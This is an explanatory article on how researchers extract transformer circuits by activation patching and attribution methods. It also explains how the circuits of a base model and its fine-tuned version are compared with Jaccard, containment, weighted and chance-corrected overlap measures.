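# Comparing circuits found separately in a base model and its fine-tuned version: node overlap, edge overlap and transfer tests

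## Circuits and how one is extracted from a checkpoint

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after its main training run, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of text, for example to make it follow instructions or improve its arithmetic. The model before this extra training is the base model, and any saved set of its weights, from before or after, is a checkpoint. It is fairly easy to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's answers, but harder to find out how it changes the computation behind them, because the two checkpoints are long lists of numbers that differ slightly almost everywhere.

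Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the workings of its parts. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers can pick a narrow task, search each checkpoint separately for the few parts that account for most of its performance on that task, and compare the results. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. Researchers make many choices when extracting a circuit, and these choices affect the comparison.

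### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which convert each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Researchers number heads by layer and by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

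Heads and MLP blocks share one channel, the residual stream. Each component adds its output to this running sum, and each later component takes the sum as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out for component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding of the prompt and $y_j$ the output of an earlier component. Since the input is a plain sum, a researcher can single out one term in it and change that term alone.

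The nodes are the model's components: the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the embedding at the start and the logits at the end (the model's raw scores for every possible next token). An edge is a directed connection through which a later component receives an earlier one's output. An edge can connect non-adjacent layers because a component's output stays in the residual stream once added. A circuit is a small subgraph of these nodes and edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task.

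*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the graph of GPT-2 small 32,491 edges under the usual convention. This convention counts separate edges into each head's query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. A head in layer $\ell$, counting from 0, has $1 + 13\ell$ nodes upstream of it: the embedding, and 12 heads and one MLP block for each earlier layer. An MLP block also receives edges from the 12 heads in its own layer.

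| Edges ending in | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| the 144 heads | 3 inputs × 12 heads × (1 + 13ℓ), summed over ℓ = 0 to 11 | 31,320 |
| the 12 MLP blocks | 13 + 13ℓ, summed over ℓ = 0 to 11 | 1,014 |
| the logits | embedding + 144 heads + 12 MLP blocks | 157 |
| all nodes | | 32,491 |

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that 28,512 of these edges, or 88%, join one head to another.

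Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the researcher chooses how detailed the graph is, and could also use single neurons as nodes or give each token position its own copy of every node. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) splits nodes by position and gets roughly 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one standard task. The number of edges also grows quickly with model size, and Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B even without splitting by position. Saying that two checkpoints share 60% of their edges therefore means little unless the reader knows which graph the edges come from.

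### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and patching

The standard task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

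They also identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of this. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Four other classes of heads help, back up or work against these. Overall, the circuit finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

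Researchers usually test whether a particular head takes part in a circuit with a corrupted prompt, a near-copy of the clean prompt with the decisive information removed. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John. In their sample, the mean logit difference falls from 3.80 on clean prompts to 0.03 on corrupted ones.

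Activation patching starts by running the model on both the clean and corrupted prompts and storing every node's activation, the vector it outputs. The model then runs on the clean prompt again, with one node's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run, and recomputes everything downstream to give a new logit difference. If the logit difference drops from 3.8 to 2.9, the node's information about the names contributed 0.9 to it. Patching a single edge replaces the sending node's clean output with its corrupted output only in the input of the receiving node, while all other nodes still receive the clean output.

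Patching is one way to ablate a component, which means removing its contribution to see what happens without it. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found this noisy, since later components may rely on the output's average value as a kind of constant. They instead used the average over sentences with three unrelated names. Conmy and colleagues prefer the activation from a specific corrupted prompt, arguing that zeros and averages can both push the network into states that no real input would produce.

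Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted prompt also largely defines the task. If the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the extracted circuit is one for preferring the right name to a random name, which is different from producing the right name. Both extractions in a comparison between checkpoints must therefore use the same pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

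### From prompts to a circuit

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a circuit discovery competition, divides the typical procedure into scoring the components and selecting some of them. In practice, there is also work to do before and after these two stages.

Extracting a circuit starts with choosing the prompts and the metric. The clean and corrupted prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their activations line up by position, and the metric should isolate the contrast of interest, as the logit difference does for IOI. The model must also be able to do the task. The shared task admits only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. GPT-2 small gets 92% on IOI but 6% on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. This requirement matters more when comparing two checkpoints. If fine-tuning taught the model the task, the base checkpoint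 may have no meaningful circuit for it, and an overlap score would then compare a mechanism with noise.

The next step is to score every edge. Exact patching takes at least one run of the model per edge per prompt, which comes to more than 32 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Conmy and colleagues automated exact patching in ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output, tests each edge in turn and permanently removes it if its removal shifts the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On a task of completing year spans, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The number of steps still grows with the number of edges.

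Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the metric as a function of the edge's activation and keep only the first-order term of its Taylor expansion, which is the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of the metric. Let $u$ be the sending node and $v$ the receiving node, $z_u$ the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ the metric with its sign reversed, so that a higher $L$ means worse performance. In Hanna and colleagues' notation the score is

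$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

The second factor is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean run. The score approximates the change in $L$ that patching this edge would produce. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every $z'_u$, and one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt give every $z_u$ and every gradient. Each of the 32,491 scores is then a dot product of these stored values.

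EAP's estimate is a linear approximation, but the true effect of patching an edge is often nonlinear. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), with EAP estimating effects at about twice their real size. The error is more serious when the gradient is near zero. For example, if a head attends so strongly to "Mary" that a slight change to its input has no effect, the gradient at the clean prompt is near zero. EAP then gives the edge into that head a score near zero, even though replacing the input entirely would have a large effect.

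EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, is Hanna and colleagues' remedy. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of blends. With $m = 1$ the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP, though it still takes very little compute. The score again estimates the effect of patching the edge, but it now uses the average slope between the corrupted and clean inputs, so an edge can still get a nonzero score when the slope at the clean prompt is zero.

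EAP-IG approximates exact patching more closely than EAP in only some respects. Its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and both methods' errors were large. But its scores correlated better with the exact ones (above 0.8 on every task), and it ranked the top few dozen edges better. This made a difference on subject–verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit of fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the embedding into the first MLP block too low. On IOI, however, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

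Each score is for one pair of prompts, so the researcher averages the scores over the dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe this average as a finite-sample estimate of an edge's mean effect over all prompts of that kind. Even the exact scores vary a good deal from prompt to prompt.

The simplest way to get a circuit from the averaged scores is to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute values. Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the logits, adding at each step the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, and then delete any node left without inputs or outputs. Using absolute scores keeps edges that lower performance, which are part of how the model behaves. In IOI, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the correct name, and a circuit without them would do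 the task better than the model does.

### Checking faithfulness

The last step runs the circuit. The model receives the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. Faithfulness is the share of performance that survives:

$$F = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $M$ is the metric. A circuit as good as the full model scores 1 and an empty one scores 0, although values outside that range can occur. On IOI, with baselines of 3.80 and 0.03, a circuit needs a logit difference of about 3.23 to reach the 85% that Hanna and colleagues aim for.

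Faithfulness percentages from different papers are not always comparable, because papers normalize differently. Wang and colleagues report that their 26 heads achieve 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, which is the circuit's logit difference of 3.10 divided by the model's 3.56, without subtracting a corrupted baseline. This hardly matters for IOI, where the baseline is close to zero. On the task of naming a capital's country, however, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of zero, meaning it favors neither the right country nor the wrong one, would have a faithfulness of 0% under Wang and colleagues' ratio and 52% under the formula above.

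A highly faithful circuit can also be missing parts. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads contribute little while the name movers are intact, so a method that scores one component at a time can easily rank them low. If a model contains two routes to the same answer, a circuit with either route may be perfectly faithful, so extractions from two models could return different routes even when both models contain both.

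### Two other ways to find edges

Path patching is the older and more manual method, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace the IOI circuit. It isolates the direct effect of a sending head on chosen receivers. The researcher stores the activations for both prompts, then reruns the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and records the inputs the receivers would get. In a final run, the researcher gives the receivers those inputs and recomputes everything after them. Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference directly, then that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 act on the queries of those three, and continued back towards the prompt. MLP blocks recompute during these runs, so a "direct" path may run through an MLP block. The 32,491-edge graph would split such a path into two or more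 edges. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the procedure into a general formalism.

Learned-mask methods find a circuit by optimisation. Bhaskar and colleagues attach to each edge a number between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations, with 1 meaning fully clean. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most of them to zero. Rounding them at the end gives the circuit. Because all the edges are optimised together, the method can detect that one edge matters only when another is present. On an IOI dataset with many sentence templates, it matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. Every circuit needs its own training run, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*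 (2025) reduces this computation by first using EAP scores to discard weak edges. Gradient scores take less compute than learned masks, and for comparing checkpoints they have the further advantage of giving every edge a number, including edges that miss the cut-off.

### Matching the units of two checkpoints

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, applied this procedure to the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their task was anchoring, the shift of a numerical estimate toward an irrelevant number in the prompt. They built 400 prompt pairs for each type of anchor, scored all edges by EAP-IG in each checkpoint, kept the top 5% and compared the lists. The two versions of a model have the same architecture and therefore the same list of possible edges. For example, an edge from head 9.6 to the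 query of head 12.3 exists in both versions and has the same place in that list.

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so lists of the same length are not enough to justify matching heads by index. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so swapping heads 9.5 and 9.6 with all their weights would not change what the model computes. If two models of one architecture are trained from different random starting points, there is no reason to expect a name mover head in the same slot in both, and comparing them index by index would be meaningless.

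Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so head 9.5 of the tuned checkpoint is head 9.5 of the base after some thousands of small updates. This is why the two are treated as the same unit. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but it weakens as the further training gets longer or more drastic, and it fails if developers insert or remove layers.

The same unit may do a different job after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the copying of names from head 9.6 to head 9.8, which is not in the IOI circuit, the match counts one head as lost and another as gained, though the overall computation may have changed little. The match can also miss a real change, because head 9.6 can stay in the circuit while the information it writes changes.

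### Four senses of "same circuit"

Claims that fine-tuning preserves or rewires a circuit often conflate several ideas. The circuits in two checkpoints may have the same nodes, meaning the same heads and MLP blocks. In the IOI example, the tuned model would still use name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, but those heads might get their inputs from quite different sources.

Two circuits with the same edges also have the same nodes, but the same nodes can be connected in many different ways, so having the same edges is a stricter condition. Overlap measures only compare lists of nodes and edges.

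A transplant test checks whether a circuit found in the base checkpoint also works in the tuned one. The researcher keeps the base circuit's edges in the tuned checkpoint, with the tuned model's own weights, and ablates everything else. The result is cross-checkpoint faithfulness, and a high overlap does not guarantee it. Hanna and colleagues report that even within a single model, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. One missing edge can cause this if everything else depends on it. Owusu and colleagues ran the transplant across instruction tuning and found that circuits sharing about two thirds of their edges sometimes transferred poorly.

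Finally, two checkpoints may run the same algorithm using different heads. For IOI, the algorithm is to find the names, drop the repeated one and output the other. Even within GPT-2 small, several backup heads copy names much as the name movers do once the name movers are removed. Showing that two checkpoints share an algorithm requires studying what each component does. Wang and colleagues examined where the name movers attend and tested whether their weights copy names in general. The correct name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also took a first look at GPT-2 medium and again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to either name. This kind of analysis takes weeks for one circuit, while node and edge overlap need only the lists that extraction has already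 produced, and most comparisons begin with overlap.

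## Measures of node and edge overlap, and the overlap expected by chance

Extraction produces two lists of edges, the circuit $B$ of the base checkpoint and the circuit $T$ of the tuned one. An overlap measure turns these lists, or the scores used to select the edges, into one number. Researchers use several measures, which can give very different values for the same pair of circuits. For one published pair, two common measures give 0.20 and 0.92.

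To see how they differ, suppose a model has only six edges. For each checkpoint, the researcher divides the absolute value of every attribution score by the sum of those absolute values, so the scores add up to 1.

| Edge | Base score | Tuned score | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
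| 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.11 |

If the cut-off keeps the top three edges, the base circuit is {1, 2, 3} and the tuned circuit is {1, 2, 5}.

### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index, which circuit papers often call intersection over union, divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

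$$J(B,T) = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|B \cup T|}$$

Here two edges are in both circuits and four are in at least one, so the index is 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. Applying the same formula to nodes gives node overlap.

The Jaccard index $J$ is lower than the fraction of edges that two partly overlapping circuits of equal size share, and the two measures are easy to confuse. If each circuit shares a fraction $o$ of its edges with the other, then $J = o/(2-o)$, because the union includes the unshared edges of both. Suppose two such circuits are reported to "share 60% of their edges". If the 60% is a fraction of each circuit, the Jaccard index is 0.43. If the 60% is the Jaccard index, each circuit shares 75% of its edges with the other.

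The index depends only on which edges are in each circuit, not on their scores. A tuned circuit of {2, 3, 5} would also have an index of 0.5 with the base circuit, although it lacks the edge that holds half of the base model's total score. In the example, edge 3 counts as completely lost because its score fell from 0.12 to 0.09 and edge 5 overtook it. A different cut-off could give a different index for the same scores.

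### Circuits of different sizes

The intersection of two circuits cannot be larger than the smaller circuit, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. This puts a ceiling on the index:

$$J(B,T) \le \frac{\min(|B|,|T|)}{\max(|B|,|T|)}$$

If a tuned circuit of 1,000 edges contains all 400 edges of the base circuit, their Jaccard index is 0.4, the highest value possible for circuits of these sizes.

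Circuits differ in size whenever the researcher fixes their faithfulness and lets the number of edges vary. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) did this in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, which compares circuits for grammatical tasks with circuits for reasoning and factual recall in five base models. For each task they took the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement needed 0.71% of the model's edges and the one for recalling the colours of objects needed 3.00%. With those sizes the Jaccard index cannot exceed about 0.24, however similar the mechanisms are. The same problem arises between checkpoints if fine-tuning changes how many edges the model uses for a task.

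One remedy is to divide by the size of the smaller circuit, a measure that papers call intersection over minimum:

$$O_{\min}(B,T) = \frac{|B \cap T|}{\min(|B|,|T|)}$$

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for the circuits that four small instruction-tuned models use to detect mistakes in worked arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the circuit for spotting a wrong calculation has 245 edges and the circuit for spotting a wrong final answer has 53, of which 49 are shared. The Jaccard index is 49/249, or 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.22 for circuits of these sizes. Intersection over minimum is 49/53, or 0.92. In Llama-3.2-3B the two measures are 0.59 and 0.75. Llama's two circuits are therefore much more alike than Qwen's by the Jaccard index, but less alike by intersection over minimum. The measures disagree because Llama's circuits are about the same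 size and differ in some of their edges, while Qwen's smaller circuit sits almost entirely inside its larger one.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used the same two measures at the level of single neurons, on a small model trained to edit strings. Most pairs of editing operations had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it overlapped more, with Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and an intersection over minimum of about 0.60. For circuits of equal size, an intersection over minimum of $o$ implies a Jaccard index of $o/(2-o)$, which is close to the values reported, so intersection over minimum adds little information here.

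Intersection over minimum has the opposite weakness to the Jaccard index, because it favors large circuits. A circuit consisting of the whole model scores 1 against every other circuit. The measure is also symmetric, so the score alone does not show which circuit contains the other.

Containment does show this, because it has a separate value for each direction:

$$C(B \text{ in } T) = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|B|}, \qquad C(T \text{ in } B) = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|T|}$$

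Containment can be measured in two directions. One is the share of the base circuit that is also in the tuned circuit, and the other is the share of the tuned circuit that is also in the base circuit. If a base circuit of 400 edges lies entirely inside a tuned circuit of 1,000, the values are 1.0 and 0.4, which suggests that fine-tuning added edges without removing any. Intersection over minimum is the larger of the two values. Papers often call containment "recall", and the order of the arguments varies, so readers have to check which circuit is in the denominator.

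Containment is hard to interpret without the circuit sizes. In their 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues observed that recall seemed to depend mostly on size. Large circuits covered other circuits better than small ones did, whatever the tasks had in common.

If both circuits have the same number of edges, all these measures carry the same information. Both containments and intersection over minimum equal $o$, and the Jaccard index is $o/(2-o)$. The choice of measure therefore doesn't matter when researchers keep the top 5% of edges in each checkpoint, as Owusu and colleagues did. But the two circuits may then not be equally faithful, so the researcher may be comparing most of one mechanism with half of another.

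### Overlap among the top k edges

A researcher can also compare the ranked lists directly, before building any circuit. If $B_k$ and $T_k$ are the $k$ highest-scoring edges in each checkpoint, the overlap at depth $k$ is

$$O_k = \frac{|B_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

In the example, $O_3$ is 2/3. Hanna and colleagues (2024) computed this overlap at every depth from 1 to 400 and found that EAP-IG's advantage over EAP is confined to the top few dozen edges, which a single value at depth 400 would not have shown. The measure does not reflect the order within the top $k$ or the size of the gaps between scores.

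Pruning can also remove some of the top $k$ edges, leaving a circuit with fewer than $k$. On subject–verb agreement, circuits that Hanna and colleagues selected with 1,000 edges shrank to 807 under EAP and 916 under EAP-IG. Two circuits extracted with the same cut-off can therefore differ in size, which again puts a ceiling on their Jaccard index.

### Weighted overlap

A weighted measure counts each edge in proportion to its score. The weighted Jaccard index divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones:

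$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(p_e, q_e)}{\sum_e \max(p_e, q_e)}$$

where $p_e$ and $q_e$ are the normalised scores of edge $e$ in the base and tuned checkpoints. In the example this is 0.89/1.11, or about 0.80, compared with 0.5 for the top-3 circuits. The difference arises because edges 3 and 5, which changed places at the cut-off, hold little of the total score, while edges 1 and 2 hold 70% of it in both checkpoints. If every score were either 0 or 1, the formula would reduce to the ordinary Jaccard index. No cut-off is necessary, since every edge enters the sum.

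Containment can be weighted in the same way. The base circuit {1, 2, 3} accounts for 0.82 of the base model's score, and the edges also in the tuned circuit account for 0.70, so the tuned circuit retains 85% of the base circuit by weight and 67% by count.

Weighting also has drawbacks. One strong edge can dominate the result. In the example, removing edge 1 and normalising the remaining scores again lowers the weighted Jaccard index from 0.80 to 0.67. Dividing by the total removes any overall change in strength, so the index would be exactly 1 if fine-tuning doubled every score. Absolute values hide changes of sign, so an edge that helped the base model and hurts the tuned one by the same amount would count as unchanged. Giving each edge two entries, one for positive and one for negative scores, avoids this. A graph with tens of thousands of edges also has a long tail of tiny scores, and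 the differences among them, which are mostly noise, can add up to a large part of both sums.

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues suggested a related measure, a weighted graph edit distance, and encouraged authors to publish their edge scores so that others could compute it. The distance $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores of each edge. With normalised absolute scores, the weighted Jaccard index can be calculated from it as $J_w = (2-d)/(2+d)$, and vice versa. In the example, $d = 1.11 - 0.89 = 0.22$.

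Hanna and colleagues tried it in the 2025 study, along with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the score vectors of two checkpoints or tasks. In these pilot experiments, both measures gave nearly the same value for every pair of circuits. The researchers attribute this to the scores, since EAP and EAP-IG order edges better than they estimate the size of each effect. The six-edge example suggests that cosine similarity would work poorly even with perfect scores. It is 0.98 there because squaring the scores makes edge 1 dominate.

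The 2025 paper nevertheless argues that an ideal measure would reflect whether two tasks use the same units to the same extent, and it proposes a weighted form of recall as one option. It reports no results with weighted recall. Its main analysis uses unweighted Jaccard indices, recall and a test of how well one task's circuit performs another task. The case for weighting is stronger when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because the two score lists concern the same task and often have similar ranges. But the scores may still be inaccurate, so a weighted result is more convincing if the researcher has checked the largest ones by exact patching.

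### Rank correlation

Rank correlation compares the order of all the edges and discards the sizes of the scores. Kendall's coefficient takes every pair of edges and checks whether the two checkpoints rank that pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The six edges form 15 pairs. Twelve have the same order in both checkpoints, two have opposite orders (3 and 5, and 4 and 5), and one is a tie in the tuned model. This gives $\tau = (12 - 2)/15 \approx 0.67$. Other versions of the coefficient treat the tie slightly differently.

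On a real graph, Kendall's $\tau$ mostly reflects the order of edges that no one would put in a circuit. If the circuit is the top 1% of edges, then in about 98% of all pairs neither edge belongs to it ($0.99^2 \approx 0.98$). In 2024, Hanna and colleagues found that the ranking from exact patching had a higher Kendall correlation with EAP's ranking than with EAP-IG's, even though EAP-IG did better at the top of the list. They concluded that the coefficient was flawed for this purpose. Between checkpoints, a low $\tau$ over the full list may mean only that fine-tuning reordered thousands of edges that have almost no effect.

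This section takes its measures from four studies, which used them to compare tasks within one model. The same formulas apply to comparisons between checkpoints.

| Study | Circuits compared | Measures of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues, 2024 | nine tasks in GPT-2 small | Jaccard index and containment for nodes and edges; top-k overlap and Kendall's coefficient for comparing scoring methods |
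| Mondorf and colleagues, 2024 | ten string-editing operations in one small model | Jaccard index and intersection over minimum for neurons |
| Hanna and colleagues, 2025 | ten main tasks in five models | Jaccard index and containment; graph edit distance and cosine similarity in a pilot |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues, 2025 | two kinds of arithmetic error in four models | Jaccard index and intersection over minimum for edges at each token position |

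### How much two random circuits share

Any two circuits drawn from the same graph will share some edges by chance, and larger circuits will share more. Both papers by Hanna and colleagues model this chance overlap with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

Let the graph have $N$ edges. Fix the base circuit $B$ and draw $|T|$ edges uniformly at random to form $T$. There are $\binom{N}{|T|}$ possible draws. A draw that shares exactly $s$ edges with $B$ takes $s$ of the $|B|$ edges inside the base circuit and the other $|T|-s$ from the $N-|B|$ edges outside it. The probability is therefore

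$$P(s) = \frac{\binom{|B|}{s}\binom{N-|B|}{|T|-s}}{\binom{N}{|T|}}$$

The average follows without the full formula. Each of the $|T|$ edges has probability $|B|/N$ of lying in $B$, so the expected number of shared edges is

$$E[s] = \frac{|B|\,|T|}{N}$$

If two random circuits each contain a fraction $p$ of the graph's edges, they share a fraction $p$ of their edges on average, and the Jaccard index at that average overlap is $p/(2-p)$. This is about 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the edges and about 0.33 for circuits with 50%. The average Jaccard index differs slightly from this value in small graphs, but the two are almost the same in a graph with thousands of edges.

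Hanna and colleagues test significance by summing the distribution's probabilities for all overlaps at least as large as the observed one. In the 2024 paper they treat a total below 0.01 as significant. In a graph of realistic size, even a very small overlap can pass this threshold. A 5% circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,625 of the 32,491 edges, and two random circuits of this size share 81 edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.6. A pair that shared 110 edges would be more than three standard deviations above chance, yet its Jaccard index would be only 0.035.

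In the six-edge example, by contrast, two random circuits of three edges share 1.5 edges on average. They share at least two edges in 10 of the 20 possible draws, so a top-3 Jaccard index of 0.5, which means two shared edges, is no evidence that the circuits are related.

### Turning an overlap into an excess over chance

The expected overlap also gives a scale on which circuits of different sizes are easier to compare. Subtract the chance value from the observed number of shared edges, and divide by the largest excess that the two sizes allow:

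$$X = \frac{s - |B||T|/N}{\min(|B|,|T|) - |B||T|/N}$$

The result is 0 when the overlap is at chance level, 1 when the smaller circuit lies inside the larger, and negative when the overlap is below chance. For two circuits that each hold a fraction $p$ of the graph and share a fraction $o$ of their edges, it simplifies to $(o-p)/(1-p)$. This equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance.

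Suppose two checkpoints share two thirds of their circuit edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.5. If the circuits each contain 5% of the graph's edges, the excess is $(0.667-0.05)/0.95$, or 0.65. If they each contain 50%, it is 0.33. When a paper reports only the Jaccard index and the circuit sizes, the reader can compute the number of shared edges as $s = J(|B|+|T|)/(1+J)$ and use it to find the excess.

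For the six edges, the excess of the top-3 circuits is $(2-1.5)/(3-1.5)$, or 0.33. The weighted measure needs its own baseline, because the hypergeometric formula only covers lists. One way to get a baseline is to shuffle the tuned scores among the edges. Averaged over all shuffles, the smaller scores add up to 0.52, compared with the observed 0.89 and a maximum of 1, so the excess is 0.77. After correcting both measures for chance, the weighted measure still shows much more agreement than the top-3 lists, though six edges are too few to support a conclusion about a real model.

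The correction matters most when a study compares node overlap with edge overlap, because node circuits usually take up a much larger part of the graph. In the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, node circuits included about 25% of the model on average, while edge circuits included a few percent or less. Two random sets that each contain 25% of the items have a Jaccard index of about 0.14, compared with about 0.01 for sets of 2%. Two equal-sized circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.2 share a third of their items, which after correction is an excess of 0.11 for nodes at 25% and 0.32 for edges at 2%.

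The gap between node and edge overlap can be even wider when the researcher derives the node list from an edge circuit by including every node its edges touch. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, and 300 edges drawn at random touch about 154 of them. Two random draws would have a node Jaccard index of about 0.95 and an edge Jaccard index below 0.005. This is an extreme case, because real circuits concentrate on fewer nodes and pruning removes some of the stray ones. Still, high node overlap with low edge overlap can occur without any shared mechanism.

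### Why uniform random selection is a weak baseline

The hypergeometric formula treats all edges as equally likely to enter a circuit, but extraction methods strongly favour some edges. In the 2025 study, every MLP block appeared in every circuit across all tasks and models, and the edges common to all circuits almost always joined one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues describe this as an MLP backbone running through the whole depth of the model.

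Because of such recurring parts, circuits for quite different tasks overlap well above the uniform baseline. The median Jaccard index between tasks was 0.11, whereas random circuits containing 3% of the edges, the size of the larger circuits in the study, would have an index of about 0.015. Even symbolic arithmetic and copying random tokens, which involve no sentences, had an average index of 0.09 with the grammatical tasks. Nearly all the overlaps were significant under the uniform baseline. The study notes that significance depends on how one models a random circuit, but it tested no other baseline.

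A base circuit and a tuned circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.11 would therefore easily pass the significance test but be no more alike than the circuits for two unrelated tasks. A comparison of checkpoints needs a baseline that accounts for components that recur across tasks.

One way is to draw random edges separately within each type, keeping the number that each real circuit has. If type $t$ has $N_t$ edges in the graph, $b_t$ in the base circuit and $c_t$ in the tuned circuit, the expected overlap is the sum of the separate hypergeometric averages:

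$$E[s] = \sum_t \frac{b_t\, c_t}{N_t}$$

GPT-2 small has 66 edges between MLP blocks, 28,512 between heads and 3,913 of other kinds. Suppose two circuits have 300 edges each, with 60 between MLP blocks, 140 between heads and 100 of other kinds. If the edges were chosen uniformly at random, the circuits would share about 3 on average. If they were chosen at random within each type, the circuits would share about 58, nearly all between MLP blocks, for a Jaccard index of 0.11. If the two circuits shared 100 edges, the excess over chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess, would be 0.33 by the first baseline and 0.17 by the second.

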